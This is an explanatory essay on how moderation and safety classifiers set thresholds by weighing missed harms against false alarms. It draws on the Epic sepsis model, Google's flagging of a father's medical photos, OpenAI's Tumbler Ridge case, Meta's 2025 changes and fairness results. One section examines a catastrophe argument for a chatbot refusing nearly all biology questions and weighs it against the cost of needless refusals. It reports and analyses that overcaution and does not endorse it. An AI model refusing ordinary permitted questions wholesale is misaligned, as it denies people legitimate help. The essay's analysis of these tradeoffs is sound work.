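If that drop held exactly, adding reminders would soon reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Suppose a clinician accepts half of all reminders when each visit has one. With two per visit, the clinician accepts 35% of them, or 0.70 per visit. The number accepted rises to 0.74 with three reminders but falls to 0.69 with four. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders may differ in other ways, so the exact turning point is unreliable. But a company that lowers its threshold could likewise catch fewer harms if the extra flags lead its reviewers to skim.

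An alarm in real use can have both low recall and low precision. Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. At the threshold examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays, with a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%.

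The result looks worse still when B is split, because doctors were already treating many of the patients the model caught. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so the hospital would have had about 38 alerts for every patient an alert might have helped. Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether staff had begun to ignore the alerts, though they warned of the burden. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures can't be used to judge its current performance.

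### The father and the medical photos

In severe cases, a mistaken flag can lead to someone losing years of online data or being investigated by the police. *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), a New York Times story, describes one such case. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco named Mark noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photos before a video appointment, and Google's software for detecting child abuse images flagged them.

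Google disabled Mark's account, and the police opened an investigation. He lost his email, contacts, photos and phone plan (The Daily Beast, *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics*). The San Francisco police found no crime, and police in Houston cleared another father in a similar case. According to the digital rights group EFF, Google refused to restore Mark's account even after he sent it the police's conclusion and a newspaper contacted the company.

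The report and the ban need to be judged separately. American law requires companies to report apparent child abuse images that they become aware of, so Google had limited choice about the report, but it was free to decide whether to ban Mark. Even if the photos justified a ban on the first day, the police investigation sharply lowered the probability that he was an abuser, and Google should have compared the new probability with its threshold.

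A working appeal process also lets a company suspend accounts on weaker evidence, because C is small if a wrongly banned user gets everything back within two days. If the loss is permanent, the threshold has to be much higher. Google raised C for its own false alarms by refusing to correct the error.

### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI faced the opposite complaint in 2026. In June 2025, its software had detected a ChatGPT account that broke its rules on violence. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told a Canadian minister that human reviewers considered both a ban and a report to the police. The company banned the account but did not report it, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (1News, 2026).

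Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the Canadian police. Edelson is a law firm campaigning on the case, so its version is not neutral. The piece also quotes OpenAI's reason for caution, that too many referrals could cause "distress" to young people if officers arrived unannounced.

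The classifier flagged the account eight months before the attack, so a table of outcomes would count the case as a caught harm. Higher recall would not have changed the outcome. The failure was in the action taken after the flag. OpenAI banned the account, but after the police released the shooter's name, it found that the shooter had used a second one.

OpenAI reports a user to the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. This test concerns q more than p, since a user can clearly break the rules on violence without seeming likely to hurt anyone soon. By February the company had loosened how it applied the test, no longer requiring a user to mention a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if it found it today. In the process set out in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, most of the company's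 actions, including bans for violence, involve only OpenAI and the user. Signs of serious real-world harm lead to a deeper investigation, and an imminent and credible risk to others leads to a police report.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to alert the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In early December, a California judge ordered the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT made public in the lawsuits, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

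Meanwhile, OpenAI has been reporting users to law enforcement. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many reports led to arrests. OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim that the reports are disrupting violent plots. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. The report may have saved a child if he is guilty, but if he isn't, a false alarm put him in custody, which is far worse than an unannounced visit.

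OpenAI also announced two milder actions in October. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation with someone who keeps fixating on hurting another person, and it will give users it predicts are under 18 less practical detail about weapons, even without a sign of violent intent. Both actions do much less damage to a harmless user than a police report does, so they can have much lower thresholds.

### Judging a threshold by one outcome

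Any threshold between 0% and 100% will produce some terrible misses and some terrible false alarms if a company applies it to enough people. So the outcome at Tumbler Ridge alone doesn't show that OpenAI's threshold was too high, nor does the outcome of Mark's case alone show that Google's was too low.

In the invented example at the start of this section, a police report was worthwhile at a 0.6% chance of an attack (p of 60% times q of 1%). If an attack that kills eight people is eight times as bad, a report is worthwhile at a chance of about one in 1,300. Whether OpenAI should have reported the shooter's account in June 2025 depends on how many other accounts looked just as alarming to the reviewers, and how many of those users went on to attack someone. If there were 100 such accounts, OpenAI should have reported all of them. If there were 100,000 and only one attack, reporting them all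 would have sent the police to 99,999 people who were not going to attack anyone, and the police might have missed the report about the shooter.

The public sees a skewed selection of cases. A missed attack makes the news, while most people the police visit needlessly have good reason to keep quiet about it. A report that prevents an attack is the hardest case to recognize, because a suspect stopped early enough looks much like someone who would never have attacked.

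A single case can still be informative. Suppose OpenAI had assumed that one in 100,000 such accounts would lead to a killing, and had seen 1,000 of them. The chance of at least one killing among the 1,000 would have been about 1%, so a killing would be a strong reason to doubt the assumption. The second account also shows that a ban can fail to keep a dangerous user away, whether or not the threshold was right.

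OpenAI could answer much of the question from its own records by counting the accounts it banned for violence in 2025, checking how many resembled the shooter's, and working with the police to find out what happened afterwards. It has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but as Rijo points out, it has not committed to including the number of bans or of reports by country.

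## Who sets the cost ratio and who bears the errors

Every threshold derived so far depends on the cost ratio r, which someone has to set by judging how bad a missed harm is relative to a false alarm. The person who sets it rarely suffers from either error.

### Ways to find the ratio

Medical researchers have asked the people affected how they weigh the two kinds of error. In a study published in 2000, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues asked 479 American women how many false alarms from mammograms would be reasonable for each life saved. Of these women, 63% accepted 500 or more and 37% accepted 10,000 or more. Women who had been through a false alarm were just as tolerant. Screening finds several cancers for each death it prevents, so the acceptable number of false alarms per cancer found would be lower.

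The cost ratio people give can depend heavily on how researchers ask for it. Boone and colleagues (2013) asked 75 patients and 50 health professionals how far they would let a bowel scan's false alarm rate rise in exchange for ten more percentage points of recall. The median answer was 45 points for cancer and 15 points for polyps, which are growths that can become cancerous. They converted these answers into 2,250 false alarms per extra cancer found and 6 per extra polyp, a 375-fold difference. The participants' answers account for a factor of 3, and prevalence, which was 0.2% for cancer and 25% for polyps, accounts for the other factor of 125. If the participants thought in percentages and ignored prevalence, most of the gap between 2,250 and 6 comes from the conversion rather than from their preferences.

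The cost ratio also depends on who is asked. For cancer, the median patient accepted 4,250 false alarms and the median professional 1,250. A company that surveys its users about refusals reaches the people who bear the false alarms, but it may leave out the victims of missed attacks, who may never have used the product. It should at least ask about numbers of people, such as how many harmless users it should suspend to stop one scammer.

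Another method is to put a dollar value on both errors. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million in 2023. Suppose a needless refusal wastes $1 of a user's time, and refusing prevents one death per 10,000 harmful requests. Refusing a harmful request is then worth about $1,320 on average, so r is about 1,300. The value of preventing a death is the firmest number in this calculation. The rate of one in 10,000 is a guess, and there is no good dollar estimate for the harm of being wrongly suspected of a crime.

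The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this is read as a cost ratio, r is 0.1 and the threshold is 91%. Volokh's *n Guilty Men* (1997) collects other numbers, from Matthew Hale's five to Maimonides' thousand, which would put the threshold between 83% and 99.9%.

The maxim also compares how many errors of each kind occur, not how bad they are. In the running example, the narrow setting misses 400 harmful conversations and raises 500 false alarms, or 0.8 misses for each false alarm. If harm were ten times as common, the same setting would miss about eight harmful conversations for each false alarm. The company would have moved close to Blackstone's ratio without changing its threshold or its view of how bad each error is.

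Finally, a company can infer r from thresholds that people already use. Since 2015, guidelines in England have generally recommended an urgent referral when an adult's symptoms suggest at least a 3% chance of cancer, which implies an r of about 32. But the people who set a threshold may have chosen it to fit the number of available appointments, or without considering how harmful each kind of error is.

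These methods will give different values of r, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, but the difference matters only if it changes which setting is best. The wide setting is best whether r is 200, from a survey, or 1,300, from a price calculation.

### When one miss could be a catastrophe

For the worst harms, the calculation can lead to blocking almost everything. The argument has five premises, here with invented numbers:

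1. Someone who gets help from a chatbot could start a pandemic that kills 10 million people.
2. A needless refusal costs little. If a million of them are as bad as one death, the pandemic is as bad as 10 trillion refusals.
3. One in a million people who ask for help with a biological weapon would otherwise cause such a pandemic, and a refusal prevents one in ten of those pandemics.
4. The company should choose whatever has the lowest expected cost, however small the probabilities.
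5. One biology question in 100,000 is a request for help with a weapon.

Refusing one harmful request is then worth a million needless refusals, so the threshold for refusing is a one-in-a-million chance of harm. The average biology question is ten times as risky, so the company should block nearly all biology questions, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. If the pandemic could kill everyone alive, the threshold would fall to about one in 800 million.

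Even if losses are bounded, a large finite loss would still put the threshold below the risk of an average biology question. To raise it even that far, the company would have to treat 10 million deaths as no worse than one million, which is hard to defend.

Rejecting the fourth premise has a drawback too. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, prove that any theory of risky choices must do at least one of three unattractive things: recommend giving up a sure good for a minuscule chance of an enormous one, allow people to pass up enormous gains to avoid a minuscule extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

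The stronger replies dispute the numbers. Other safeguards, such as companies that refuse to synthesize dangerous DNA, may stop most attempts that the chatbot helps. If they stop 99%, the threshold rises a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. An attacker may also be able to get the same help from another model or a textbook. If a refusal prevents one pandemic in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the threshold also rises a hundredfold.

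The second premise is also doubtful, because blocking research can lead to deaths. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug developed from snake venom, and notes that making live vaccines requires growing the pathogen they protect against. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented about 20 million deaths in their first year, so delaying such a vaccine by even a few days could lead to many thousands of deaths. If one blocked question in ten million delays a discovery enough to cause 1,000 deaths, the average needless refusal is about 100 times as bad as the second premise assumes.

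With all three changes, the threshold is about 50%. Reasonable-sounding inputs can therefore support blocking nearly all biology requests or only those that are more likely than not to be harmful.

But a company that isn't sure which inputs are right can't just pick the reassuring ones. Suppose it is 99% confident in the two replies about safeguards and alternatives, and gives the original figures a 1% chance. Refusing a harmful request is still worth about 10,000 needless refusals at their original value, and the threshold is about 1%. The company should then answer ordinary biology questions and refuse any that look even slightly like an attempt to build a weapon.

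This makes the catastrophe argument a good reason for a low threshold but a poor one for blocking a whole subject indefinitely. It is most persuasive for a new model that is ahead of its rivals. Anthropic says its tests showed that Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities unavailable elsewhere. If so, the reply that attackers have alternatives is wrong for now.

### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

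A single r can be reasonable on average while one group bears far more of the errors. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main detection signal in OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images tagged as Black 2.5 to 4 times as often as those of other groups.

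Overall recall can hide this gap. If a tenth of the images were tagged as Black and recall on the rest were 87%, overall recall would be 84%.

A single threshold can still treat groups unequally. If the classifier gives lower scores to equally clear evidence of abuse when the child is Black, the same threshold requires stronger evidence before anyone acts, so the platform is in effect using a lower r for those children. Lowering the threshold for all images would catch more of this abuse but also raise more false alarms. Better training data could reduce the gap without adding false alarms, though Rodriguez and colleagues point out that OpenAI depends on other organizations for its data. They also note that other developers publish no such figures, so their classifiers could be better or worse.

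Some groups also get more of the false alarms. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on popular hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The labels were part of the problem, because people were less likely to call a tweet offensive once told about its dialect.

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate, and they missed hate expressed indirectly. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (2024), Leu, Nakashima and Garcia found that three popular classifiers wrongly flagged pictures of women as sexual more often than pictures of men, even when the pictures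 showed everyday activities.

Developers can reduce some of these errors without giving up recall. OpenAI made artificial training sentences from patterns such as "[subject] is selfish", filling in either a demographic group or an object such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 of these sentences to the training data for an earlier version of its moderation model raised the area under the precision-recall curve for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. The company says the added sentences also reduced bias "to some degree".

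### Why the rates can't all be equal

An obvious demand is that a classifier should have the same recall, the same false alarm rate and the same precision for every group. When prevalence differs between groups, this is generally impossible. The precision formula from the first section, written in odds, shows why:

odds that a flag is correct = odds of harm in the group × recall / false alarm rate

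If a classifier has the same recall and false alarm rate for two groups but prevalence differs between them, its precision must also differ, except in extreme cases, such as when it never raises a false alarm.

Suppose the company uses its narrow setting on two groups of users, with a prevalence of 0.2% in the first and 0.05% in the second. Recall is 60% and the false alarm rate is 0.05% in both groups, so precision is 71% in the first but 38% in the second. To raise the second group's precision to 71% at the same recall, the company would have to cut that group's false alarm rate by three quarters. Innocent people in the first group would then be four times as likely to be flagged as innocent people in the second.

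This conflict became famous in 2016, when ProPublica examined software that predicts whether defendants in a Florida county will reoffend. Among those who didn't reoffend, the software rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The software's maker replied that its precision was similar for both groups. Both claims were roughly right. Chouldechova (2017) and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) then proved that such conflicts are unavoidable when prevalence differs between groups and prediction is imperfect.

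Which error rate to equalize across groups depends on whom the errors hurt. When a classifier looks for child abuse images, recall matters most to the children in the pictures, and the false alarm rate matters most to people who upload innocent ones. The children and the uploaders may belong to different groups. Precision matters to the reviewer or police officer who decides how far to trust a flag.

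The proofs don't justify the gap in OpenAI's results. When prevalence differs between groups, at least one of the three rates must also differ, but it doesn't have to be recall. Unequal prevalence also doesn't explain why one group's abuse is harder for a classifier to recognize.

### Who pays for each error

A company hears about its false alarms quickly, because customers complain or leave. Missed harms often fall on people who aren't customers and never learn that a classifier could have helped. A company that considers only its own costs will therefore tend to use too low an r for harms to outsiders. Lawsuits and public anger can instead lead it to set r too high. If a court might punish the company for failing to report an attacker, but nobody will punish it for reporting a novelist to the police, it has a reason to report too many people.

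Moderation also costs money. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much, using 540,000 tweets that native speakers had labeled. The tweets came from one day in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter. About 0.29% were hateful, and 80% of those were still online five months later.

No threshold gave any classifier both high precision and high recall, and results were especially poor for non-European languages. But the classifiers ranked tweets well, with about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2% of scores. On those figures, about one in 22 of the tweets in that top 3.2% would be hateful, which is far too few for automatic removal but may be enough for human review.

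Tonneau and colleagues then simulated that kind of review. The moderators Twitter reported having would have prevented only about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of that engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's global revenue, while the maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act is 10% of global revenue. They conclude that the fines are high enough to make moderation the rational choice if regulators enforce them. By the same figures, a company that cared only about money would hire the moderators only if it thought the chance of a maximum fine was above 13%.

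Companies that sell classifiers have little reason to publish their error rates. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new child abuse images. Buyers therefore have few alternatives, and the first company to publish imperfect results has no competitors' figures to compare them with. Buyers often can't find out whether a vendor trained its classifier on real abuse images or combined a nudity detector with an age estimator, although the two approaches miss different things. As a result, some buyers set their thresholds wrongly or give up on the tools. OpenAI published its model card seven months after the paper came out.

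### Meta requires more confidence

In January 2025, Meta publicly changed its cost ratio. Mark Zuckerberg announced that its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" and called this a trade-off (Truth on the Market, 2025). Meta would keep searching for illegal and severe violations but would mostly wait for users to report milder ones. It relaxed some of its rules at the same time. The company's Oversight Board later said that Meta had announced the changes "hastily", with no public information about any prior review of their effect on human rights (Washington Examiner, *Meta oversight board wants company to address 'human rights impact'*, 2025).

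Meta reported fewer false alarms in 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and says that mistakes in the United States halved by the end of March. By the summer they had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts worldwide precision in the first half of 2026 at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

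A drop in mistakes is less impressive if removals also fell. Ynetnews reports that Meta's automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, while removals following user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million.

Suppose Meta had been removing 1,000 posts, 150 of them by mistake. If mistakes fell by 75% and precision rose to 91%, it would now remove about 420 posts, 38 of them by mistake. It would wrongly remove 112 fewer posts but leave up about 470 that it used to remove correctly, or roughly four for each mistake avoided. That is a good trade only if r is below about 0.24, meaning that a wrongful removal is more than four times as bad as leaving a violating post up. This might be true for mild insults but hardly for death threats. The estimate is rough because it mixes American and worldwide figures,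 and because some of the 470 posts may no longer break the rules.

Meta's own figures show little increase in harm. Prevalence, the share of views that went to violating content, stayed about the same in most categories in early 2025. On Facebook, bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its work on reducing mistakes. But SMEX (2025), a Lebanese digital rights group, objects that Meta had begun measuring violations against looser rules, so figures from before and after the rule change aren't comparable. Later changes in reviewer training also affected some prevalence figures, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

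Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision by checking a sample of the content it removed, so the figure doesn't measure missed harms.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, independently counted abuse in nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) gives the counts and the total number of comments used to calculate the shares below.

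| | Six months before | Six months after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | | |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Hateful comments | 6,900 | 30,000 | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 0.71% | 0.71% |

Threats quadrupled, but the number of comments also grew by a factor of 2.5, partly because Meta had begun recommending more political content. As a share of comments, threats rose by about two-thirds and bullying didn't rise. The count still matters to a politician who receives four times as many threats, but the share better reflects the effect of the weaker filters. The rise in the share could also have another cause, since a new president took office in the same month and CCDH had no comparison group. CCDH also used language models to classify the comments, with a reported accuracy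 of about 79%.

Meta replied that hateful conduct had not become more prevalent during 2025 (The Star's *Watchdog* (2026)). Both claims could be true, because comments aimed at 100 politicians are a tiny part of Facebook. The evidence suggests that Meta's change reduced wrongful removals and probably left more abuse online, at least for some public figures, but it is too weak to show how much more. CCDH's early forecast of 277 million additional harmful posts a year looks far too high, since annual automatic removals fell by about 36 million.

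Meta may face less of a trade-off between missed harms and false alarms in future. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that the company's newer AI systems caught more than twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

### What regulators require

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to report each year on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". They must also report how many users complained about moderation decisions and how often the platform reversed those decisions. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU report twice a year and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. Meta moved its reports to a half-yearly schedule partly to match this requirement.

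The Act doesn't define the rate of error. A platform can report the share of its automatic removals that it later reversed, which leaves out wrongful removals that users didn't appeal and harms the software missed. The Act also doesn't require platforms to report error rates by race or dialect, so a gap like the one in OpenAI's model card could go unreported.

In Britain, Ofcom's codes of practice on illegal content say that large or risky services should set internal targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation. The codes also say that certain services should strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall in software that matches uploads against known child abuse images, taking into account the risk on the service and the share of matches that are wrong. This comes close to recommending a cost ratio, but the codes let each company choose the ratio and don't require it to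 publish its targets or reasoning. Ofcom can separately order services on a special register to publish annual transparency reports, and it decides what each report must contain.

Without setting r themselves, regulators could also require companies to estimate missed harms from a random sample of traffic and to state how many false alarms they accept for each extra harm caught. For abuse images, which outsiders can't legally hold, François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children keep a secure test set. Developers would submit their classifiers and get back error rates for each group of children, without seeing the images.
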